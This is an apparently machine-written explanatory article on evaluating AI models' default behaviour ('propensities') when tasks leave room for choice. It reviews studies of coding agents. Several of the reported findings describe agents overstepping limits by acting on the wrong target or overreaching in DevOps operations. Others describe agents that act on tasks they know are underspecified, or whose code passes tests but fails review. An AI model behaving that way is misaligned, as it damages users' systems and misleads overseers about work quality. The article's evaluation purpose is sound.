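# Personality and Fit Evaluation for AI Models: Measuring What a Model Does When the Task Leaves It a Choice

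## What a capability test leaves unmeasured

A personality or fit evaluation tests how an AI model tends to behave when its instructions allow more than one acceptable way to do a task. Most tests of language models are capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do a task, usually by its success rate under conditions that bring out its best performance. "Personality" here refers to habits that an observer can see in a record of the model's work, such as whether it asks before guessing and how much of a file it changes, not to an inner life. These habits matter most to someone choosing between models that can all do the job.

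Suppose a company's software reads dates from spreadsheets that customers upload, and a test of the date parser fails. An engineer writes a ticket saying that the parser breaks on some inputs and asking for a fix. She gives it to two coding agents, which are language models that work in steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a terminal. Both finish with every test passing. One, the patching agent, changes three lines. In its closing message, it also notes that the parser reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March, that some customers may mean 3 April, and that the ticket doesn't specify which is right. The other, the rewriting agent, replaces the whole module and reports only that the tests pass. The new parser also has to read 03/04/2025 one way or the other, but the engineer won't learn which until a customer complains.

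A benchmark that runs the tests gives both agents full marks, which is correct as a measure of capability because both can fix the parser. But the ticket left open how much code to change and what to do about a doubtful date. That room for choice is slack. Slack doesn't include deleting the failing test so that the rest pass. No sensible reading of the ticket permits that, so an evaluator should count it as a failure rather than a style of working.

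A model's default behaviour is what it does when its instructions don't settle the matter. If the engineer adds "keep the change small" to the ticket, the rewriting agent may well produce a three-line fix too. She has then learned that the agent follows such an instruction, but nothing new about its default. A single run is also weak evidence of a default, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same agent with the same ticket may patch in one run and rewrite in the next. An evaluation of defaults therefore has to estimate a propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, as distinct from whether it can.

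A behavioural axis is a dimension on which models may differ, with a definition and a fixed set of labels. The size of the change is one axis, and the reporting of doubtful cases is another. To use invented numbers, over a hundred tickets like this one the patching agent might make a minimal change 81 times, tidy the surrounding code 15 times and rewrite the module 4 times. Its behavioural profile is that distribution together with its distributions on the other axes. Fit is how well a profile matches what a particular job or user needs, which is close to what work psychologists call person-environment fit. A team that must review every line before tonight's release wants the patching agent, while one that has meant to replace the old parser for two years might prefer the rewriting agent, provided it can get that agent to mention the dates.

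### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists had earlier drawn a similar distinction for people. In his textbook on psychological testing, Lee Cronbach separated tests of maximum performance, which show how well someone can do when trying hard, from tests of typical performance, which show what the person usually does. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the number of items cashiers scanned and entries they voided over ordinary shifts, and maximum performance by timing the same kind of work over short periods of observation. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, so a manager who hired on the timed test would have learned little about how cashiers usually perform.

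Sackett and his colleagues proposed that a test measures maximum performance when people know they are being evaluated, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and face a test short enough to hold their attention. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* applies the contrast between typical and maximum performance to traits. Psychologists usually treat a personality trait as a summary of what someone typically does, and intelligence as the limit of what someone can do with full effort. A woman who is talkative on most days therefore counts as more extraverted than a quieter acquaintance, even if the acquaintance could be more talkative than her for an evening, given a good enough reason.

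The wording of a question can turn a test of maximum performance into one of typical performance, or the reverse. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* discusses the suggestion that a maximum-performance test should ask people "What should you do?" and a typical-performance test "What would you do?", but rejects it for its own purposes because "should" brings in duty and propriety. A similar problem arises in testing agents whenever the prompt includes a line such as "be careful and thorough, and flag anything unclear". If the agent then flags 03/04/2025 as an ambiguous date, the evaluator learns that it can do so on request, but not whether it would have done so unasked.

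In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that psychologists could not study personality apart from the situations people were in, and in 1973 he described which situations leave room for it. Individual differences show in ambiguous situations and hardly show where everyone reads the situation the same way, expects the same response to be right, and has both a reason to give it and the skill to do so. In the standard example, bold and timid drivers both stop at a red light, so stopping reveals little about either, but the bold ones speed up at yellow. Psychologists now call the degree to which a situation determines behavior situational strength, and later work breaks it into the clarity of the cues, their consistency with each other, the constraints on what a person may do, and the consequences of doing it.

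All four have counterparts in a ticket. An instruction to change only the line that raises the error and to list every ambiguous input is a red light, because it leaves the model little choice, while a request to fix the parser is a yellow one. Capability benchmarks consist mostly of red lights because a grader needs a clear criterion. But that clarity leaves little room for models' habits to differ, and any remaining differences don't affect the score.

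The evidence for situational strength in people is decent but somewhat patchy. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found in 2009 that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations with weak situations than in those with strong ones, as the theory implies. But Maaß and Ziegler reported in 2017 that the strength of situational cues did not change how much narcissistic people promoted themselves. An evaluator of models can therefore use the idea when designing tasks, but should check on each axis that loosening the instructions makes the models differ more.

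As with people, a model's limits and its habits are separate quantities, and its habits need room in which to appear. But the gap between best and usual work has different causes. In people it comes largely from motivation, whereas much of a model's gap comes from outside the model, through the prompt, the number of attempts, or the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, a system prompt and a loop in which to act). A model also does not tire over a shift, and in most tests each run starts with no memory of the others. An evaluator can therefore give the same model the same ticket two hundred times, which a psychologist cannot do with a cashier. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but evaluators should not assume that this affects them the way a supervisor with a stopwatch affects a person.

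### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) treats an AI system's capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning properties that consist in what the system would do under certain conditions. Its main example is fragility. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding out how the chance of breaking changes with the force.

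For an AI system they write the quantity as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the behaviour of interest, $\pi$ stands for the properties of the context and $\theta$ for the properties of the system. To measure a disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies $\pi$ and records how the probability of $v$ responds. Capabilities and propensities share this form and differ in which part of $\pi$ does the work. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem or the number of digits in its operands. A propensity varies with incentives: whether the user offers a moral justification for the request, whether the user seems to be in urgent need, whether anything in the context suggests oversight. The curves may differ in shape as well. Success tends to fall steadily as a task gets harder, whereas a propensity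 can be unwelcome at both ends, since too much honesty may be as unsafe as too little in some tasks.

For the date parser, the demands would include the number of date formats and how tangled the existing code is. The incentives would include a deadline in the ticket, or a remark that the reviewer dislikes long changes. Neither family quite covers the main difference between the two agents, because the ticket didn't mention reporting and gave no reason to prefer silence. Voudouris and colleagues say that demands and incentives may not be the only sensible division of $\pi$, and they list the ambiguity of the prompt among the further dimensions that could each define a disposition. Slack is largely a dimension of that sort, so "propensity" has a wider sense in the evaluation of fit than in their work, and includes what a model does when the incentives don't favor any option.

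Two of their requirements for measurement apply directly to evaluations of habits. First, the evaluator has to specify what is being tested. A "model" may mean the bare trained network, the network with a system prompt and safety filters, or the full product with its retrieval tools, and each of these has its own dispositions. They compare this to a fragile glass inside a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but anyone who shakes the box is testing the glass and the box together. If the patching agent's system prompt includes "prefer minimal diffs", the three-line fix may be due to the prompt rather than the network. Second, the evaluator must define the contextual variables in advance and independently of the results. Otherwise "an ambiguous ticket" comes to mean a ticket on which agents behaved differently, and the finding that agents differ on ambiguous tickets is true by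 definition.

The paper offers a programme more than a method, with toy illustrations instead of data. Even the illustrations are hard to get right. The one for propensities is meant to measure honesty under pressure, but it defines the behaviour $v$ as giving disallowed procedural advice, which is a different thing. A trait's name can very easily stop matching the behaviour being measured, and the only real protection is a written definition of that behaviour.

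### The two evaluations as formulas

A behaviour evaluation has much the same parts as a capability evaluation. *Toward a public science of model behavior* draws the parallel: a capability evaluation needs tasks that stand for the wider field and some means of scoring the model's solutions. For behaviour, the tasks become situations with slack in them, and the scoring of solutions gives way to a judge, often a language model with a written rubric, that reads the trajectory (the full record of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results) and scores it for the behaviour in question. The evaluation then estimates

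$$B(M) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim M(s)}\,\big[J(\tau)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the system under test, including its harness, $D$ is a distribution over situations $s$, $\tau$ is a trajectory the system produces in $s$, and $J(\tau)$ is the judge's score. In practice the evaluator runs each of $N$ situations $K$ times and averages the $NK$ scores. Running 40 tickets 5 times each gives 200 trajectories. $J$ could be 1 when the closing message reports the doubtful date and 0 otherwise. If the patching agent then reports the date in 150 runs and the rewriting agent in 20, they score 0.75 and 0.10, even though their pass rates on the tests could be identical.

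A capability evaluation under best elicitation estimates something else:

$$C(M) = \max_{e \in E}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,\big[\text{success}(M, e, t)\big]$$

where $t$ is a task from a set $T$ and $e$ is a way of getting the work out of the model, for instance a prompt, a set of tools or a budget of attempts. The maximum makes the difference. Evaluators who look for the limit of an ability are right to try many prompts and keep the best, and since they can never try them all, their result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The same procedure would ruin a measurement of habits. An evaluator who tunes the prompt until the rewriting agent reports every doubtful date has found out what the agent can do and has wiped out the default she wanted to know. In a behaviour evaluation the prompt belongs inside the situation $s$, and it should resemble what real users write.

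The choice of $D$ can strongly affect the score. If only one ticket in five contains a doubtful date, an agent that reports every doubtful date scores 0.2, and a careless reader will conclude that it hides them. Evaluators should either build $D$ from situations in which the behaviour can occur or average over only those situations.

Voudouris and colleagues' criticism of benchmark scores also implies an objection to averaging at all. They imagine someone with no theory of heat who dips eight odd indicators into a cup of tea (tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate, somebody's hand), gets a reaction from five, and concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number rises with the heat of the tea but doesn't measure anything in particular. The same objection applies to $B(M)$. An agent that reports every doubtful date that touches a payment and none that touches a log file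 may score 0.5, and so may an agent that reports at random half the time, but only the first has a policy that a user can rely on. The remedy is to keep the average as the headline figure and publish beneath it how the rate of reporting changes with the stakes, the vagueness of the ticket, and the presence of a deadline. This breakdown requires more runs, but for most purposes it is worth the money.

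### When an agent does not ask

The line between "can" and "tends to" is less clean than the two formulas suggest. Take the rewriting agent's 0.10. It may not have noticed that 03/04/2025 has two readings. Or it may have noticed, picked one and moved on. The rate of reporting is a product of both steps:

$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{notice})$$

An agent that reports one doubtful date in ten scores 0.10, whether it noticed only that one or all ten. A single sentence in the system prompt may be enough to get an agent to report what it already notices. The same sentence does little for an agent that doesn't notice the problems, and may well lead it to report many invented doubts.

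A capability probe can partly separate an agent that missed an ambiguity from one that noticed it and said nothing. The evaluator gives the agent the same code and ticket and asks it to list the inputs that have more than one reading. If 03/04/2025 appears on the list in 95 runs out of 100, ignorance is a poor explanation of the agent's silence. But the question hints that ambiguous inputs exist, so the probe can overstate what the agent notices unprompted. The agent's visible reasoning sometimes helps too. If it weighs the two readings in a run whose closing message mentions neither, the agent noticed the ambiguity in that run and didn't report it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the two readings, that is only weak evidence that the agent missed the ambiguity.

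Capability and propensity cannot be fully separated, because looking for gaps is itself a habit. An agent may be able to recognise an ambiguity in the customer data but miss it because it does not open the data by default. Broader traits have the same problem. A model that learns more facts will give more true answers, so its truthfulness score will rise even if its honesty has not changed. The practical approach is to report the capability result beside the propensity result, and to be cautious about attributing behaviour to character when the capability score is low.

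### Code that passes the tests and cannot go in

The best evidence of how much tests leave out in real projects comes from software engineering, where a test suite and a human maintainer can both judge the same work. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gave 18 issues from two large open-source repositories to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not have merged any of them as they stood.

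Each submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem that METR looked for. The shares, split by whether the code passed the tests, were these:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
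| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests made no large difference except in the first row. Four runs are far too few to establish that, but it is what we would expect if the tests measured little beyond the core function. METR estimated that repairing the submissions that passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole job, but called the estimate very rough. The repositories also had unusually strict standards, and the agent ran in a basic harness.

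A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores such changes by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that such judgments are noisy. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score. After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

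The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. These differences already give a coarse profile of each model. However, METR removed leftover debugging files before review, so as not to penalise agents for failing to clean up something nobody had told them to. This discarded evidence about a default behaviour, namely whether an agent cleans up without being asked.

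METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompts might well have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Graders can also reject work that a reviewer would accept. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written to check one specific change may be too strict and fail a valid solution that takes another route. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in 1 of 27 issues.

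These findings show that tests leave much of an agent's behavior unmeasured, but not all of that behavior is up to the agent. If a project requires documentation, an agent that omits it has broken a rule, even if no test enforces the rule. The choice between a three-line fix and a rewrite, by contrast, is often left to the agent. An evaluator has to read the project's standards to tell which choices are open.

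Like a test suite, a maintainer's decision to merge is a poor measure of behaviour. Developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written refactoring requests in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), and many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) likewise found that quicker merges and higher acceptance did not consistently go with better code afterwards. Rejections are no easier to interpret. Some of the reasons for rejection in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describe conduct, such as insufficient verification and disregard of the contribution guidelines. But maintainers also rejected requests merely because they looked machine-made, and in most cases they gave no reason. A busy maintainer might have merged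 the rewriting agent's new parser the same afternoon, and the merge would not have shown how the agent handled 03/04/2025.

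## Writing tasks that leave the model a choice

The simplest way to write a task with slack is to start from a complete one and reopen a single decision. The complete version then serves as a control, because it shows what the agent does when the decision isn't its own. Here is the date-parser ticket in full:

> The importer rejects dates written with dots, such as 03.04.2025. Make `parse_date` accept them. Our customers always put the day before the month, so that example means 3 April. Change nothing outside `parse_date`, add one test, and use only Python's standard library.

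The ticket leaves a competent engineer very little to decide. Each version below changes one part of it and keeps the repository and the rest of the wording the same.

| Version | Change to the full ticket | What the agent must now settle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Delete the sentence about day and month | Whether to ask, look for evidence in customers' files, or pick an order, and whether to mention having picked one |
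| Unnamed tool | Replace "use only Python's standard library" with "use whatever works best" | Whether to write the parsing code or install a date library, and which library |
| Conflict | Replace the sentence about day and month with "Customers use both orders. Import every row, but never store a date that may be wrong." | Which instruction gives way when a row says 03.04.2025 |

An evaluator can also give the agent a much broader request, such as "make date imports less painful for our customers", or no task at all.

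### Removing a fact

Deleting a fact from a ticket is the best way to find out whether an agent asks or guesses, because the evaluator knows what is missing and can supply it on request. The result is misleading if the agent can find the fact elsewhere in the repository. For example, if a sample file contains the date 25/04/2025, a careful agent can work out that customers put the day first, and it is right not to ask. The evaluator therefore has to search the tests, comments and data for such clues before using the ticket.

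*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed information from all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarized each issue briefly, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail. An agent then received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user to question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full issue and a list of the files to change, and answered only from those. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

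Without a prompt to interact, the models almost never asked anything. In a separate experiment, the models randomly received either the full issue or the summary, with varying encouragement to ask questions. The neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask when it had only the summary, and how often it asked needlessly when it had the full issue.

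| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Llama shows why the full version has to stay in the evaluation. Under strong encouragement it asked about 94% of the summaries, which looks like excellent attention to gaps until one sees that it also asked about 93% of the complete issues. A better measure of whether an agent responds to the gap is the difference

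$$\Delta = P(\text{ask} \mid \text{gap}) - P(\text{ask} \mid \text{no gap})$$

which is 0.01 for Llama under the strong prompt and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.

To test whether asking helped, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. All six solved more issues with the simulated user than with the summary alone, a relative improvement of up to 74%, but fewer than with the full issue. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, and Llama reached 54%. These figures measure how much answers help an agent that is required to ask, but not how often an agent would get answers by choosing to ask. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one.

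The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about behaviour that the code couldn't settle. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions straight away, including some whose answers were in the code. Counting questions alone would therefore make Qwen look more careful than the Sonnet models.

Two features of the design limit how well the results apply to real tickets. The summaries lost many details at once, especially code snippets and error messages, some of which people tend to include even in vague issues, so the gaps were more obvious than most gaps in practice. Qwen 3 Coder also filled some gaps using prior knowledge of the projects, which are public. An evaluator who reuses a public benchmark can guard against this by changing the fact as well as deleting it, so that an agent relying on prior knowledge of the original project guesses wrong.

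*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions. An evaluator can use the same measurement to choose which facts to delete from a task, since an agent has no good reason to ask about a fact that doesn't affect the work.

### Agents that guess the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the missing information far more systematically. It covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where a wrong guess can delete something. Each of its 69 task families centres on an operation such as deleting a stale branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool.

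Every family comes in 32 versions, which differ along three axes:

- Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the user states the action.
- Target certainty, also with four levels, runs from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, with two levels, places the operation on a contained surface or on a shared or production one.

For each of the 69 families, the team wrote the fully explicit prompt by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 69 = 2,208 prompts. The environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same within each family.

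For each run, a script compares the state of the system before and after. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. It is labeled "wrong target" if the agent acted on a different object, and "overreach" if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. A run can receive both of these labels. If the agent took no action, a judge model classifies its closing message as asking a question, refusing, or deferring (which includes plans, analyses and dry runs). A human annotator agreed with the judge on 85 of 100 such cases.

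The five configurations combine three models with three harnesses (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex). All ran without asking for permission before each action. Figures are percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overreach | Wrong target | Either violation | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 26.0 | 15.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
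| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 31.0 | 20.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 31.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 13.1 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 31.4 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

The abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary by wrongly deleting branches as 55.8–67.8%, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the share is 27.0–46.3%, which is still high.

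DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of its runs and hardly ever asked. It would rank first on a leaderboard of completed tasks. Haiku 4.5 acted in about half of its runs and asked in most of the others.

Uncertainty about the target caused the most harm. As the target went from a unique name to the vaguest phrase, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Among those runs, safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6% and actions on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Blast radius had almost no effect on how often agents acted, with 65.5% of runs on contained surfaces and 64.0% on shared ones. This should worry anyone who expects agents to be more cautious near production, although the paper varied the danger only through the wording and at only two levels.

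Overreach also varied with the part of the system that the task touched. In seven of the nine categories, it occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where a change to a shared mechanism can affect much more than the object the user named.

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, and suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. Vague intent had a less regular effect. In Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the rates of asking across the four levels of intent were 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6%. But the vaguer levels also add hints of a production environment, so it is hard to tell whether the vagueness or the hints caused the jump to 63.1%.

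The harness also affects how often a model asks the user. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after a dry run instead. Ji and colleagues think this may be because the Codex harness offers an explicit way to ask, but they didn't test that.

Used as a behavioural profile, the benchmark mixes choices with errors. Even when the prompt says only "the old one", one object counts as correct, and deleting another is a failure under any reading. The model's real alternatives are to ask, defer, refuse or look for more evidence, so the last three columns of the table reveal more about its habits than the first four. Some safe successes on vague prompts are lucky guesses. The results come from simulated systems and three models, two of them small for their model families, so they are better evidence of which wordings cause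 trouble than of how often trouble occurs with the strongest current agents.

### Taking away the goal

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). At each moment they replaced the task description, which contained the user's whole request, with "xxxx" and kept the history, the current observation and the list of available actions. They instructed the models to think and then give either one action or one question for the user. Five models answered ten times at each moment, for a total of 20,000 responses.

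GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted more than 90% of the time in all three. Context explains much of this variation. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the history suggested a next step, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe. It acted in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

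Some models noticed that the task was missing and carried on. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in its reasoning that it didn't know what the user wanted. Qwen3.5-Plus bought a grey curtain, reasoning that the user presumably wanted grey because it had itself selected grey a step earlier. In terms of the product formula for reporting, these agents succeeded at noticing and failed at what they did next. Liu and colleagues cite other recent studies in which models detected an ambiguity but didn't ask about it. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the gap in under 3% of its actions in each environment, but its visible analysis had a median length of 106 characters, so the low rate is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

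Acting without a goal is sometimes reasonable. Opening a drawer, for example, suits many household tasks and does no harm. A judge model therefore decided whether each action depended on the missing details. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged that details were missing and then acted, 48.3% of its ALFWorld actions depended on those details, compared with 99.1% in WebShop, where the available actions mostly select options or buy things. Counting every action as a failure to ask would have overstated the agent's failures in ALFWorld.

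Masking the request is a good test of whether an agent depends on it or merely continues work already under way. For the date parser, the evaluator would stop a run just after the agent opens `parse_date`, blank out the ticket, and see whether the agent's next step is an edit or a question. The result is weak evidence of the agent's ordinary habits, because real users don't write "xxxx" and the model has to continue a run whose earlier reasoning it can't see.

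Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task. He ran each model three times for ten cycles, with a memory store and a tool for sending messages to a human operator. In 7 of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, in 4 it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in 7 it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, set themselves a project in every run. One o3 run designed a search algorithm modelled on ants, added a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then checked the code for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Grok 4 did each of the three activities once.

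The results are striking but less spontaneous than they look. The system prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, told it to choose what to explore, and explained that it existed in cycles. Combined with a notebook and one person to talk to, these instructions come close to an assignment. The runs were consistent partly because Szeider kept the randomness of most models' output low. The operator's replies also steered some runs. In one, Opus took up the meaning of finitude after he mentioned that he was mortal.

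The study's most useful measurement for a profile may be the number of messages each model sent the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 per run and o3 averaged 0.7. The difference might carry over to an agent waiting for its next job, the situation this method suits best, but that would need to be tested. The difference is poor evidence about how either model would handle a ticket.

### Open requests and unnamed tools

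Most real requests fall between a ticket with one gap and no ticket at all. "Make date imports less painful for our customers" has dozens of good answers, so an agent's response shows how far it extends a task and what it does unasked. The AgentHabit benchmark uses everyday tasks to test for such habits. However, two agents given the same request may do different jobs. If one improves an error message and the other adds a preview screen, the second will have changed more code, but that doesn't show which agent makes smaller changes when fixing a parser.

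A prompt can specify everything about a job except the tool, so that the model has only the tool to choose. An evaluator can often identify the choice from the project's list of dependencies. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this way. They used four new projects, 20 categories of tool and 100 prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication". With three models and three runs each, they collected 2,430 responses and could identify a main choice in 2,073.

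The agent chose GitHub Actions 94% of the time for automated testing and release. In 12% of all choices, it wrote its own code instead of adopting a product. Its favourite tool in a category stayed the same across five phrasings 76% of the time on average, but it changed with the project. For hosting, the agent chose Vercel for every JavaScript web project and Railway for 82% of the Python ones. A profile that lists a preference for Vercel therefore describes the test projects as much as the agent.

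The headline percentages also leave out how often the agent checked with the user, which many users would care about. Of the 357 responses without an identifiable choice, the agent asked a clarifying question in 136 and requested permission in 68. These are choices too, and omitting them makes the agent look more decisive than it was.

Amplifying, the firm that published the study, later ran the same prompts on newer models. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the share of custom code rose from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Claude Fable 5. When asked to "add caching" to a Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a popular data store, and asked for permission to edit the files. Fable 5 wrote its own small cache and noted that Redis could replace it later. Amplifying sells such benchmarks to makers of developer tools, who have an interest in the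 subject, but the comparison uses the same prompts and projects for each model, and the trend also appears within several categories.

The trend partly reflects practical obstacles as well as taste. In one run, Fable 5 explained that it had written its own sign-in code because Supabase, a hosted service, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. Supabase was therefore much harder to use in the test environment than custom code. An evaluator who wants to learn an agent's preference has to make every option usable, for instance by supplying test accounts or, in the date-parser case, by allowing the agent to install packages.

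The language of the prompt can matter too. Amplifying reports that the same questions led to different choices in English and Chinese. Wording also changes the task, since "what should I use" invites advice while "add" tells the agent to start.

A request that leaves out a requirement doesn't always leave the model a choice. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave two agents six prompts that described a web app's features but not its security defaults, then ran 33 exploit tests on the code. The method is good at revealing what agents do unprompted. But the prompts didn't ask for safe password storage because no client should have to, and an agent that stores passwords as plain text has done the job badly. The agent's framework can also determine security defaults before the agent does anything. Ong and Vikati say that the overall scores "mostly tell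 a framework story", and the study has only 12 sessions.

### Conflicts between rules

Unlike a gap, a conflict shows which of two good things a model gives up. Conflicts are hard to write because the model may find a way to satisfy both instructions. In the conflict ticket, an agent might do so by importing the row and leaving its date blank. That is a better answer than sacrificing either instruction, but the evaluator will see no trade-off unless the database requires a date.

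Writing such conflicts by hand is slow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) automated the process for conversations to test model specifications, the written rules developers set for how their models should behave. The study started from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote user requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with the good of the business.

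Neutral requests often let a model satisfy both values with a mild answer, so the team had the models write two more variants of each request, in which the user already leaned towards one value or the other. For the conflict ticket, one variant might mention a customer who is furious about missing rows, and the other a refund that went out on the wrong day. After dropping refusals and incomplete outputs, the team had more than 410,000 requests. The auditing tools Petri and Bloom also have models write situations, though mainly to look for harmful conduct.

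Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched each response to a point on the scale. The disagreement on request $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r^{v}_1, \ldots, r^{v}_{12}\big)$$

where $r^{v}_i$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$. If the scores are 5 for half the models and 1 for the other half, $D$ is 2. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 as high, a level that is possible only if at least two models differ by 3 points or more. In a set of 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 did so across most of them.

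To relate disagreement among models to the written rules, the team checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response complied, and unclear cases counted as failures. In 1,000 randomly drawn requests, all five responses passed for 76.1% and all five failed for 1.1%. In 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figures were 17.9% and 5.1%.

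Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on the requests that every model failed, because those may expose a contradiction in the rules. The 17.9% are more useful for finding where the rules leave a model a choice. In one of those cases, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused. The rules allowed both responses, and most users would notice the difference.

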